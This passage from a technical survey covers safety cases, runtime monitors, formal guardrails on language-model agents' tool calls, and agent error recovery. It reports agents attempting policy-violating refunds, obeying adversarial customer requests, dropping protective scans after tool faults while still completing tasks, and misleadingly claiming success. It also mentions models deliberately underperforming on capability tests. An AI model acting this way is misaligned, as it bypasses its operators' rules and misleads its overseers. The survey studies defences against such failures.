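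These monitors can raise many false alarms, because a slight change in lighting may switch a neuron on or off. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, reduces the problem with bound propagation, the technique used to verify ACAS Xu. For each training input, the method calculates how far each neuron's value could move if the input changed by at most Δ. If a neuron might be either on or off, the monitor accepts both. This gives the following guarantee:

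if the monitor warns, no training input is within Δ of the new input

Engineers can measure this distance between the images or between the network's internal representations of them. In a laboratory test with a small vehicle on a track, the method cut false alarms from 0.62% to 0.125% of inputs and detected unusual conditions such as darkness or ice about as often as before. At ten images a second, a false alarm would occur about every 80 seconds instead of every 16.

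The guarantee is about similarity, so it does not establish whether the network's output is correct. A warning can accompany a correct output, as in the construction worker example for the autoencoder. The monitor also gives no warning when the network is wrong about an input that closely resembles its training data, which can happen if someone mislabelled the training example or if a small detail changes the correct answer.

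The guarantee limits when the monitor may warn but never requires it to warn, so a monitor that never warned would satisfy it. This is a practical concern, because Cheng found that some monitors with no false alarms raised few warnings of any kind.

Even so, unfamiliar inputs are more likely to produce errors. In Cheng and colleagues' 2018 experiments, the monitors flagged a significant share of misclassifications with few false alarms. This result is statistical and applies to particular test data, so a safety case should present it separately from the proof.

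### Objections to assurance cases

People who write a safety case usually want the system to pass, so they may look for evidence that supports their claims and overlook evidence against them. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) reports that this confirmation bias has contributed to severe accidents.

The Assurance 2.0 method is intended to counter it by requiring authors to search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument, and record their answers to them. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false, such as "SMIRK often fails to brake for construction workers". An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for a claim, such as "cones and pyramids don't represent the objects on a real road".

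Whoever makes the safety argument must then refute each defeater with evidence, change the argument or the system to address it, or accept it as a remaining doubt. For the construction worker, they could add people in work clothes to the training data or exclude roads with roadworks from the system's permitted use. But defeaters help only if someone thinks of them, and nobody turned the construction worker figures in SMIRK's results tables into an objection. An outside reviewer with a reason to find faults would probably help more than adding to the argument diagram.

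Another objection is to giving the whole argument a confidence figure. Suppose a top claim depends on five smaller claims, and engineers are 95% sure of each. Multiplying gives 77% if the doubts are independent, while a rule that takes the lowest confidence gives 95%. Both figures could be far too high if all five claims depend on the same unrealistic simulator. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined a dozen proposed methods in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2017) and found that they could give implausible answers.

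*Assurance 2.0* (2020) recommends "confirmation measures" to assess the strength of evidence. One such measure compares how likely the evidence is if a claim is true with how likely it is if the claim is false. In an invented example, a good out-of-distribution detector has a 99% chance of rejecting every pyramid in a test, and a poor one has a 90% chance. The good detector is only 1.1 times as likely to pass, so passing is weak evidence that a detector is good. If the chances of correctly handling a set of shop mannequins were 80% and 20%, the good detector would be four times as likely to pass. The probabilities are guesses, but the calculation can at least show which tests are worth running.

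Critics also argue that safety cases can look formal when they aren't. A GSN diagram has precise symbols and numbered boxes, but its claims are ordinary sentences, and an arrow means only that the author thinks one claim supports another. SMIRK's two limits for missed sequences, 99% and 97%, show how an inconsistency can remain in such a structure.

One reply is to let a computer check the argument. *Assurance 2.0* calls for reasoning that is deductively valid wherever possible, meaning that the conclusion must be true if the supporting claims are. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) analyzes assurance cases with logic programming, in which a computer draws conclusions from explicit facts and rules. If engineers entered both of SMIRK's limits in a common format, even a simple program could detect that they conflict. But it couldn't determine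 whether 99% is safe enough or whether the simulator resembles a real road.

### What standards and the law require

The traditional car-safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. A pedestrian detector can be dangerous without malfunctioning, so ISO 21448 covers hazards from systems that work as designed but perceive their surroundings badly. Engineers who follow it reduce the risk from known dangerous situations and search for unknown ones. ISO 21448 is the closest that car standards come to a general treatment of silent errors.

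Two other standards focus on autonomy and AI. UL 4600 requires a safety case for vehicles that drive without human supervision, and their makers are expected to keep checking it against experience on the road. It doesn't prescribe particular technology or set a maximum error rate. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles and also requires a safety argument. Both leave most decisions about what a system should do after an error to its developers.

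*Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) reports that EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, began its guidance with learned components that assist a human. In 2024, EASA extended the guidance to systems that work with people as a team. ASTM F3269, the run-time assurance standard behind the TaxiNet monitors, gives more specific guidance on responding to errors in components that engineers can't certify in the usual way.

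Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". These measures are optional, and the article doesn't specify how quickly a system must detect an error or what state it must reach afterwards. A developer could therefore comply with a vaguely specified fallback.

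The EU has also postponed these duties. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts. Even then, Article 15 would not apply directly to a system like SMIRK, because cars and aircraft have their own approval rules. But the EU must take the Act's requirements into account when it updates those rules.

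Legal liability also affects who is willing to sign a safety case. SMIRK's industrial partners were so wary of it that the project removed most of the record of which company contributed what. That is understandable for a research demonstration, but someone has to take responsibility for the claims in a real car's safety case.

### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

Researchers now want to extend safety cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) contributes to this debate from the tradition that produced AMLAS. It defines a safety case as an argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy "in a given context". SMIRK's context was a single type of road with at most one pedestrian. A general-purpose model may both write software and answer medical questions, and its developer can't list everything users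 will ask it to do.

Arguing only about the worst outcomes can make the task manageable. *Safety Cases* (Clymer et al., 2024) describes four types of argument. A developer can claim that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, that the model can be trusted not to cause one, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

A claim of inability is simple to state, and developers can test it by asking the model to perform dangerous tasks. An obvious defeater is that the testers failed to bring out what the model can do. It might succeed with a better prompt, further training or new tools, and it could also have underperformed deliberately. The argument also weakens as models improve, because they begin to succeed at tasks they used to fail.

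*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to these arguments. Resolving every defeater can take a long time, so the paper also proposes a way to decide which to investigate first. Finding a serious flaw early can shorten people's exposure to it.

Arguments from control are the closest to the engineering in the earlier cases because they don't assume that the model is right or well-intentioned. They depend on what the surrounding software can observe and block, much as the argument for the taxiing aircraft depended on its monitors and brakes. The developer must show that the controls cover every route by which the model could cause serious harm. This is more feasible when the model can act only through a known set of tools than when its answers to people could cause the harm.

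## Formal rules on the tool calls of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools, such as a customer database or a payment service. The model writes the tool's name and arguments as text, and ordinary software runs the tool. That software can check each call before running it. Unlike a camera image, a call has named parts that a rule can refer to. A rule can therefore require an agent to identify a customer before refunding an order, without formally defining good customer service.

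*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that enforces formal rules on an agent's tool calls while the model generates its next call.

### From a policy to a formula

Agent-C records each tool call in a trace, along with its arguments, its output and relevant facts from the tools' databases at that moment. Developers write rules about the trace in a small language. A "Before" rule requires one call to be preceded by another, an "After" rule requires one call to be followed by another, and a "Forall" rule requires every call to a tool to meet some condition.

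With simplified names, "authenticate the customer before issuing a refund" becomes:

for every step t: if call t is refund(order, payment), there is a step s < t where call s is find_user(email) and output(s) = owner(order)

Without the last condition, a customer could identify himself truthfully and then claim a refund on someone else's order. The trace may not show who owns the order, so Agent-C looks this up through a read-only function that the tool's developers provide.

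When the model proposes a call, Agent-C adds it to the trace and passes the trace and the rules to Z3, an SMT solver. Z3 searches for a continuation of the trace that satisfies every rule, and Agent-C accepts the call only if Z3 finds one. If Z3 runs out of time, the call does not run. If a rule requires identification before a refund, a refund without it fails because no later call can satisfy the rule. If a rule requires the agent to close every file it opens, opening a file passes because the agent can still close it.

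This test is more lenient than a shield's because it requires only one compliant continuation. The agent may never make the calls in that continuation, or a tool may fail, so Agent-C checks the trace again when the model tries to end the session. If a required call is missing, Agent-C marks the session as ending in an error. The proof of compliance for whole sessions excludes such sessions.

### A refund, call by call

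In one test, a customer who paid by credit card wants to return a whole order for a refund to a PayPal account. The shop's policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card. Without a guardrail, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, attempted the PayPal refund even though its instructions included the policy.

The table shows how the session could run with Agent-C. The blocked PayPal refund and the transfer to a person come from the published account, and the other steps are a reconstruction.

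| Step | Proposed call | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the order | No earlier call has identified the owner | Agent-C discards the call |
| 2 | Find the user by email | No rule applies | The tool returns the customer's ID |
| 3 | Look up the order | The ID matches the order's owner | The tool returns the order, paid by credit card |
| 4 | Record that the customer confirms the return | No rule applies | The confirmation enters the trace |
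| 5 | Refund to PayPal | PayPal is neither the original method nor a gift card | Agent-C discards the call |
| 6 | Transfer to a person | No rule applies | The tool runs |

How Agent-C retries after a discarded call depends on the model. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can read the probability of each possible next piece of text. It goes back to where the model began the tool's name and samples again, with a penalty on the rejected text. Companies that host closed models don't reveal all these probabilities, so Agent-C has to send the whole prompt again. In tests with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the agent produced 40 to 54% less output and completed more tasks when Agent-C went back than when it sent the prompt again.

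If the model still hasn't produced a compliant call after a set number of attempts, Agent-C adds an error message to the model's context and runs none of the tools named in the rules. Agent-C thus detects and signals the error but leaves the response to the model. The remedy is obvious after step 1, but after step 5 the model could either offer a refund to the credit card or bring in a person, and the payment rule doesn't specify which.

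### How much the rules helped

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. It has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. They added 17 adversarial tasks to each set, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. They compared Agent-C with DynaGuard, in which a second language model judges each call, and AgentSpec, which checks calls against rules that developers write.

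In the table, "compliant" is the share of ordinary tasks in which the agent broke no rule, and "useful" is the share it completed without breaking a rule.

| Model and guardrail | Retail: compliant | Retail: useful | Airline: compliant | Airline: useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, none | 37.7% | 25.5% | 35.3% | 17.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, DynaGuard | 77.1% | 9.6% | 69.4% | 17.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, AgentSpec | 84.1% | 37.4% | 79.3% | 38.7% |
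| Qwen3-32B, Agent-C | 100% | 53.3% | 100% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, none | 93.0% | 76.5% | 70.0% | 42.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Agent-C | 100% | 80.5% | 100% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, none | 91.9% | 71.0% | 71.3% | 38.0% |
| GPT-5, Agent-C | 100% | 73.6% | 100% | 42.8% |

Agent-C helped the weaker model most. On the airline tasks, though, Qwen3-32B did slightly better with AgentSpec, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's gain was less than one task in 50. In the adversarial retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in five of 17 cases without a guardrail and in none with Agent-C. Agent-C also slowed Qwen3-32B on ordinary tasks, from an average of 333 seconds per task to 480.

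The claim that Agent-C maintains or improves utility depends on how Kamath and colleagues define utility. They count a task as a failure if the agent completes it by breaking a rule, so stopping that violation cannot lower the score. Agent-C can lower the score only by blocking a legitimate action or disrupting the rest of the session. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it removed violations from 30% of the airline tasks but raised utility by only 1.5 percentage points, so most of those tasks still ended without a correct result.

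### What "100% conformance" covers

Agent-C never runs a call that fails its check, so the 100% result is expected from the proof, and the experiments mainly confirm that the program works as designed. The agent's tool calls all satisfied the formulas, but they could still have violated the shop's policy.

The policy's payment rule requires an existing gift card in the customer's account, but the published formula tests only whether the payment identifier contains the text "gift_card". Kamath and colleagues call the formula a faithful translation. It would accept a gift card that belongs to somebody else, although the refund tool may do its own check of the card.

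The trace can also differ from what happened in the conversation. Some actions need the customer's explicit confirmation, so the team added the tool in step 4 to record it. Because the model itself makes that call, a formula can check that the record exists but not that the customer agreed. The authentication rule likewise checks that the agent supplied the right email address, but it can't establish that the person in the conversation owns that address.

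Agent-C also assumes that no other process changes the tools' data. If a second agent refunds the same order between the check and the call, the result of the check is out of date. The rules cover only tool calls, so the agent could still wrongly tell a customer that the shop never gives refunds, and this error would be silent because it breaks no formula.

### Verifying a plan before the first call

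Agent-C checks one call at a time, so an agent may get halfway through a task that it has no permitted way to finish. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) is designed to prevent this by having the model write a complete plan and verifying it before any tool runs.

Every tool has a contract in the style of Hoare's preconditions and postconditions. The contract for a payment tool might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee a confirmation number. Policy rules are again formulas over the trace. They can also require a value to come from a particular source. For example, a rule can require a refund amount to derive from an earlier reservation lookup, so a number that the model made up would violate it.

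The plan is a flowchart of tool calls, with conditions that decide which branch to follow. Soteria translates it for Dafny, an automatic program verifier, which checks three things:

- Every call meets its tool's precondition.
- The plan has no unreachable steps or dead ends, so some branch applies to every result that the contracts allow.
- Every path through the plan obeys the policy.

In the paper's example, a customer wants to cancel a flight. The plan looks up the reservation, checks that the booking is less than a day old and cancels it. The policy also requires the agent to check that the customer hasn't already flown part of the trip. Dafny detects the missing check, and the model gets a diagnosis and can retry up to eight times. In one airline test, 65 of 68 plans passed within this limit when the model could reuse verified sub-plans for standard procedures, compared with 38 of 60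 when it had to write everything itself.

A verified plan doesn't guarantee that the agent complies, because the model may depart from the plan. With verified plans and sub-plans alone, GPT-5.4-mini complied in 80% of airline tasks. Soteria therefore adds a run-time monitor that checks every tool call, as Agent-C does. Adding the monitor raised compliance to 100%. When the monitor blocks a call, the agent looks for another branch in the plan and falls back on its own reasoning if there is none.

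A fully verified plan has a branch for every result that satisfies the postcondition in the tool's contract, even an unexpected one. If a result breaks the postcondition, Soteria aborts the task, because the proof relied on the contract being true. Aborting doesn't undo earlier calls, so if the agent has cancelled a flight and the refund tool then returns no confirmation number, the customer is left with no flight and perhaps no refund. The monitor would accept a wrong result that satisfies the contract, such as an out-of-date record showing that nobody has flown.

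He and colleagues tested four models on 207 tasks. Soteria had no violations with any of them. The results for Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the four, were:

| Tasks | Completed, no guardrail | Completed without violations, no guardrail | Same, best of three other guardrails | Same, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| 114 retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
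| 43 on files and documents | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

On the airline and retail tasks, planning helped the agent avoid violations and complete far more tasks. But on the file and document tasks, Soteria completed 18.6%, while the unguarded agent completed 30.2%, including those where it violated rules. On two of the three task sets, the agent completed fewer tasks without violations under the other guardrails than with no guardrail, so blocking can make an agent less useful.

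Soteria also makes a new plan after each message from the customer, which raised the cost of an airline task from $0.32 to $0.80. The comparison of guardrails did not include Agent-C, so it doesn't show which of the two systems is better.

### Turning a written policy into logic

Somebody has to write the formulas for both systems. For Soteria, a language model drafted them and the researchers checked them clause by clause. This took a few hours for each set of tasks and produced 24, 33 and 41 formulas. When the researchers audited the results, they still found wrong and missing rules, which they corrected. The reported 100% therefore applies to the corrected rules, and a company that had deployed the first version would have enforced its mistakes.

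Kamath and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the retail rules, and Qwen3-8B achieved the same compliance and utility with these as with the handwritten rules. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one test on one short, well-organised policy.

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies and concludes that writing the specification is the bottleneck. Its main figure comes from *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), where only 24.8 to 34.2% of models' translations from ordinary language into PDDL, a standard formal language for planning problems, were correct. The models read descriptions of simple problems, such as rearranging stacks of blocks, and had to write the starting state and the goal in PDDL.

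GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced valid PDDL in 96.1% of cases and a problem that a planner could solve in 94.4%, but it described the right problem in only 24.8%. Gemma 2 27B, the best model after extra training, reached 34.2%. Given a wrong but solvable description, a planner returns a correct plan for the wrong task without any sign of an error.

To measure this, Zuo and colleagues turned the model's answer and a reference answer into graphs of objects and facts. They added any facts that must hold whenever the goal does, then tested whether the two graphs matched. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (2026) still uses this check, but only for a few kinds of problem that support it, and has to compare the structure of the answers for the rest.

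The 24.8% is a poor guide to how often a current model would mistranslate a refund policy. The models are old, the task was to describe a planning problem, not a safety rule, and accuracy rose considerably when the researchers ignored one common mistake, declaring types for objects where the problem had none. The gap between 94.4% and 24.8% is the more lasting result, because it shows that a formula can pass every automatic test of form and still have the wrong meaning. Zuo and colleagues could detect this because they had reference answers, which a company formalising its own policy for the first time does not have.

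### Does blocking prevent agents from finishing?

Dantas and colleagues also report that, with 94% of unsafe actions blocked, agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings. They attribute this to agents finding other unsafe routes after a block, and call the effect the verifier tax. These results seem to contradict Agent-C's results on the same benchmark.

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran the original study, *The Verifier Tax*, on two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B. They used the same numbers of retail and airline tasks as Kamath and colleagues, for a total of 2,970 sessions. The verifier was the same language model that proposed the calls, not a formal checker. In one version, it judged them with the policy rules in its prompt. If it rejected three proposals in a row, the system ran the third anyway.

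| Model and tasks | Completed, no verifier | Completed safely, no verifier | Completed, policy verifier | Completed safely, policy verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe completion was already close to zero without a verifier, and adding one never lowered it. This table therefore does not support one of the survey's main claims, that enforcement reduces safe completion. Agents with a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text as those without one.

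The evidence that agents respond to blocked calls by looking for other unsafe routes is also weak. The most common violation was using an identifier with no proper source, and the study's main example comes from an agent with no verifier. Over 95% of the streaks of consecutive rejections were only one rejection long. The agents mostly failed because they were poor at the tasks. Safely or not, they completed only 21.3% of tasks without any rejection or tool error, compared with 18.7% of tasks in which the verifier rejected something.

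The 94% figure applies only to GPT-OSS-20B on the retail tasks, and it is hard to reconcile with the other results. An audit found identifiers without a proper source in 93.7% of that model's retail sessions, and nearly all the tasks it completed under the policy verifier contained a violation. A verifier that stopped 94% of violations should have left far fewer. The rule that lets a call through after three rejections explains little, because it applied in only 28 sessions. The verifier and the audit more probably counted different things as violations. The audit's definition includes any identifier that doesn't come from the tools' data, which, read literally, would cover an order number that the customer had supplied.

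Several differences could explain why Agent-C did so much better. Its solver applies the same formulas every time and can look up who owns an order, while Sah and colleagues' verifier had to judge from text. Agent-C also never runs a call that it has rejected. Kamath and colleagues simulated customers with Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Sah and colleagues used a much smaller model, which may have been less reliable at giving the agent the details it needed. The size of the agents' models probably doesn't explain the gap, because Qwen3-8B was smaller than either of Sah and colleagues' models and still completed 42% of retail tasks compliantly with Agent-C. Applying Sah and colleagues' audit to Agent-C's traces would show how much of the gap comes from a stricter definition of safety.

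Dantas and colleagues rate nine main claims from this evidence on GRADE, a four-level scale from medicine, and give seven of them the lowest rating, "very low". These seven include the translation figures, the verifier tax and 100% conformance in closed domains such as Agent-C's. The rating means that the true figure is likely to differ substantially from the reported one, usually because the claim rests on one or two studies in a narrow setting. When three of the reviewers repeated the search in September 2026, they found ten eligible studies that the first search had missed.

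The label "very low" seems right for the verifier tax. It fits Agent-C's 100% less well, because that figure follows from a proof and would not change with a larger sample. The uncertainty about Agent-C's figure comes from the formulas and the assumptions about the tools, which engineers have to recheck for every new policy.

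## What language-model agents do after a tool fails

When a tool fails, a language-model agent usually receives an explicit error message, whereas a program gets none when a neural network misreads a camera image. Conventional software handles the error with code written in advance, but an agent's model has to work out a response when the error occurs. It may retry the call, pick another tool or rewrite its plan. Rules on tool calls, such as Agent-C's, can block a bad response, but they mostly leave the model to decide what to do instead.

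*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) lists several ways that agent frameworks, the libraries that connect models to tools, handle tool failures. Google's ADK has a plugin that retries a failed tool up to three times and prompts the model to reflect on the error, while OpenAI's Agents SDK turns the error into a message to the model. The content of the message can matter a good deal. In one study the paper cites, feedback that named the permitted alternatives raised the number of tasks a model repaired from 14 to 36 out of 50.

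### A catalogue of exceptions and handlers

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELDA*, try to replace improvised error handling with a catalogue of exceptions. They reviewed 55 studies and collected 36 types of exception, grouped by which of 12 parts of the workflow they affect, such as the goal, the memory or a tool. They also record whether each type arises in planning, execution or both. For example, an ambiguous goal is a planning problem, an unavailable tool is an execution problem, and corrupted memory can cause trouble in both.

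Some papers on language-model agents use "exception" more broadly than programmers do. They apply it to a call to an unavailable tool, which normally returns an error, and also to silent errors, such as a wrong sum from a calculator tool or a fact the model made up. A handler for silent errors is useful only once someone has built a detector for them.

Each handler in SHIELDA has three parts:

- **Local handling** deals with the failed operation. There are 40 options, including retrying after a delay, switching tools, repairing the plan and asking a person.
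- **Flow control** decides whether the agent continues, skips the step or aborts.
- **State recovery** does nothing, restores the agent's internal state from a checkpoint, or compensates by running an action that reverses an effect outside the agent.

These options allow 360 combinations, of which Zhou and colleagues list 48 as handler patterns. Of the 48, 38 do nothing to recover state, including the standard pattern for a failed tool call, which is to retry and continue. This is reasonable if the failed call changed nothing, but a payment request that timed out may have gone through.

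SHIELDA's worked case uses AutoPR, an open-source agent that proposes changes to software projects on GitHub. A user asked it to add a person as a reviewer and then state in the project's README file that a review had been requested. AutoPR decided to edit the file that controls the project's automation, and GitHub rejected the edit because the agent lacked permission. Retrying could not help, so SHIELDA's escalation step would trace the file name in the error message back to the agent's plan, reclassify the problem as a planning fault, and request a new plan that does not change that file.

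The new plan created a text file asking the person for a review and changed the README as requested. Zhou and colleagues count this as fulfilling the user's goal, which is hard to accept because they had invented the reviewer's username for the test, so no plan could have added that person. The agent should have reported that the user didn't exist. Instead, it proposed a README announcing a review request that no real person would receive.

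SHIELDA cannot catch this because its handlers have no preconditions or postconditions. It doesn't define what must be true after a recovery, so there is no property to prove or even test. There is also little evidence that the process works. Zhou and colleagues analysed the logs by hand and simulated the recovery run, and they acknowledge testing only one deliberately constructed case. They did not measure how often the classifier would choose the right exception type.

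### When the scanner is down

Suppose a user asks an agent to upload a report to an outside service. The agent must first scan the report for sensitive information and check that it has authorisation. If the scanner is down, the agent can try another scanner, wait, or stop and tell the user. It can also upload the report unscanned, which would still fulfil the user's request.

In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents drop a protection in this way. They tested seven models on 12 task templates, four each for changing files, uploading files and querying databases. Each task ran with no faults, with random faults, or with faults aimed at a protective step such as the scan. They judged the 756 runs by what happened to the files, uploads and databases, not by what the agents reported.

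| | No faults | Random faults | Faults in a protective step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that ended normally | 251 | 247 | 249 |
| Lost a protection after a fault | none | 9 (3.6%) | 41 (16.5%) |
| Lost a protection for any reason | 33.5% | 37.2% | 49.4% |

In 39 of the 50 runs that lost a protection after a fault, the agent still completed the task. A benchmark that checks only for completion would count those 39 as successes.

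The gap between 41 and 9 is partly due to the two kinds of run not encountering faults equally often. The last row is more worrying, because the agent acted without a required protection in a third of the runs with no faults. GPT-4.1 mini never dropped a protection after a fault, but only because it so often ignored protections from the start, in 25 of its 36 runs with targeted faults. DeepSeek Flash kept every protection in all 36 of its runs. The agents differ so much that the average of 16.5% is a poor predictor of how any one of them will behave. The seven models include some from 2024 and none from Anthropic or Google.

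The wording of error messages made little difference in a further 1,296 runs with four models, in which Ma and colleagues varied how the tool described its failure. Agents lost a protection in 43 of 143 runs with "failed", 44 of 143 with "incomplete" and 48 of 142 with "unknown". In some conditions, agents could also check signed evidence of whether the protection was in place. In 68 runs, the agent went on planning unprotected operations after the check had correctly shown that it was not. Detection and signalling both worked in those runs, but the agent responded wrongly. Yuan and colleagues found the same pattern in most of the catastrophic failures they studied in conventional distributed systems.

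### Obligations that survive a new plan

Ma and colleagues' remedy, ARGUS, moves the protections out of the agent's plan and into a contract that people write and the model can't change. The contract attaches obligations to effects rather than to steps in the plan. Whenever an upload happens, by whatever route, a valid scan must exist, even if the agent has dropped the scan from its plan.

ARGUS has three components. An obligation manager keeps track of which obligations have valid evidence. For a proposed action *a* in the current state *s*, it computes the outstanding obligations:

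U = {o in O(P, a, s) such that o has no valid evidence in E for state s}

*P* is the contract, O(P, a, s) is the set of obligations that apply to the action, and *E* is the evidence collected so far. The action may run only if U is empty. For an upload, the evidence names the user, the file, the destination and a digest, which is a short code computed from the file's contents. If the contents change, the digest no longer matches. An invented run shows the effect:

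| Event | Scan | Authorisation | Upload allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user authorises the upload | missing | valid | no |
| The scanner fails | missing | valid | no |
| A second approved scanner passes the report | valid | valid | yes |
| The agent corrects a typo in the report | out of date | out of date | no |

The second component, a plan validator, tries out a proposed recovery on copies of the files to catch steps in the wrong order. For example, an agent that must keep the original version of a file has to copy it before editing it. Copying it afterwards uses the same two tools and also produces a backup file, but doesn't preserve the original.

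The last component checks the obligations again immediately before each effect, because circumstances can change after a plan has passed. Ma and colleagues tested this with scripted cases in which the authorisation expired, changed or could no longer be confirmed after the initial approval. ARGUS stopped all 112 such operations with a live authorisation check and none without it.

### No losses in 576 runs

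The main evaluation had 864 runs, using four models, the same 12 templates, and tools that either worked or failed. Each combination ran three times without a defence, three times with ARGUS blocking unprotected actions, and three times with ARGUS also giving guidance on how to recover. There were 97 losses of protection in the 288 runs without a defence and none in the 576 runs with ARGUS.

Blocking alone sometimes left the agent stuck. When tools failed, GPT-4o mini completed only 9 of 35 tasks with blocking alone, but 21 of 33 with guidance. DeepSeek Flash went from 28 of 36 to 35 of 35. Without a defence, DeepSeek V4 Pro completed all 36 tasks but kept the protections in only 19. With blocking alone, it completed nearly all of them safely, so it needed little further help. Qwen Plus gained less from the guidance than GPT-4o mini or DeepSeek Flash. Without a defence, it had completed only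 7 of 36 tasks with the protections intact. The guidance seems to have mattered more than the plan validator, since agents executed only 21 validated plans in the whole experiment.

Observing no losses in 576 runs doesn't prove that losses never happen. Tools failed in only 288 of the runs. If those runs were independent, the 3/*n* rule, which applies when no losses are observed, would give 95% confidence that the true rate of loss is below about 1%, compared with about 0.5% if all 576 runs counted. The runs also share 12 templates. If all runs of a template always had the same outcome, there would be only 12 independent trials, and the bound would rise to 22%. The appropriate bound is somewhere between 1% and 22%, and it applies only to tasks like these.

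The design supports a stronger argument than the statistics do. If every sensitive operation passes through the check, the check tests the right condition, and nothing changes between the check and the effect, then no unprotected operation can happen, whatever the model decides. Ma and colleagues state these assumptions and note that a correctly placed gate should produce zero losses, but they have not proved that their program satisfies the assumptions. An agent that can also run arbitrary commands might easily break the first assumption, because it could upload a file without using the registered upload tool.

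### Undoing what has already happened

ARGUS prevents effects that lack protection, but a task can also fail halfway, after some legitimate effects have occurred. The standard solution in databases is the transaction. *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) defines a transaction by three properties: it happens completely or not at all, its effects survive later failures, and it leaves the data in a correct state. For example, if a bank's computer crashes after taking money from one account but before adding it to another, the database rolls back the transaction, restoring the first balance.

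A database can roll back a transaction because it controls all the data involved and records each change. An agent's tools often belong to different companies, and some of their effects occur outside any computer. Lecture slides on *The Transaction Concept* give the example of a cash machine that has paid out money. In The Register's interview *Deconstructing databases with Jim Gray* (2006), Gray said that after an action that can't be undone, such as drilling a hole in a piece of metal, the best available option is a new transaction that reverses the effects as far as possible.

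*SAGAS* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) describes a method for handling failures in long tasks. A saga is a sequence of short transactions, and either all of them succeed or the system runs compensating transactions to amend what it has done so far. Suppose an agent has to create an invoice, update a customer's record and email the customer. If the update fails, the agent can cancel the invoice. If it had already sent the email, the best it could do is send a correction, so a sensible designer puts the email last.

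Several recent systems adapt these ideas to agents:

- *SagaLLM* (2025) saves the inputs and outputs of each step and uses them to compensate after a failure. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) objects that SagaLLM relies on a language model to choose the compensating action and its inputs, so the recovery can itself go wrong.
- *Cordon* (2026) holds back a task's external effects, checks them all together and then releases or discards them. This avoids the need to undo anything, but it is harder to apply when a later step needs the real result of an earlier one, such as a booking number.
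- *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) sorts actions into those that the agent can compensate for fully, partly or not at all, and requires explicit authorisation for the last group. It describes rollback as the area where current production software falls furthest short of its design.

### Did the payment go through?

Compensation requires the agent to know which actions took effect, and it may not be able to tell after a failed call. If an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer and the connection drops, either the request or the confirmation may have been lost. Retrying is right if the request was lost, but charges the customer twice if only the confirmation was.

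*UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents built on two small open models recover from tool faults in 12 workflows. It paired each run that had a fault with a matching fault-free run, to separate poor recovery from a general inability to do the task. The agents completed 83.5% of the fault-free runs. When an action succeeded but its confirmation was lost, they recovered correctly in only 46.7% of the cases where the matching fault-free run had succeeded. Simply retrying duplicated an effect in 53% of trials.

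The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a code attached to a request so that the service can recognise a repeat and ignore it. It eliminated duplicates at the three services that supported it. Across all 12 workflows, however, the share of trials with duplicates fell only to 45%, because most services ignored the key. The agent's software cannot supply this protection if the service doesn't offer it.

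Even if the service reports that a payment doesn't exist, a slow request may still go through later. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a controller that tracks every state consistent with the evidence and permits an action only if it would cause no new violation in any of them. Models reached a certified completion in 30 of 58 cases with a planner's advice, compared with 9 with the evidence alone. In a separate test without language models, simpler strategies certified as many completions as the planner, 28 of 37, so elaborate planning may not be necessary.

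### What recovery should preserve

These methods suggest an invariant, a condition that must hold throughout a task however often the plan changes. Whenever an action takes effect:

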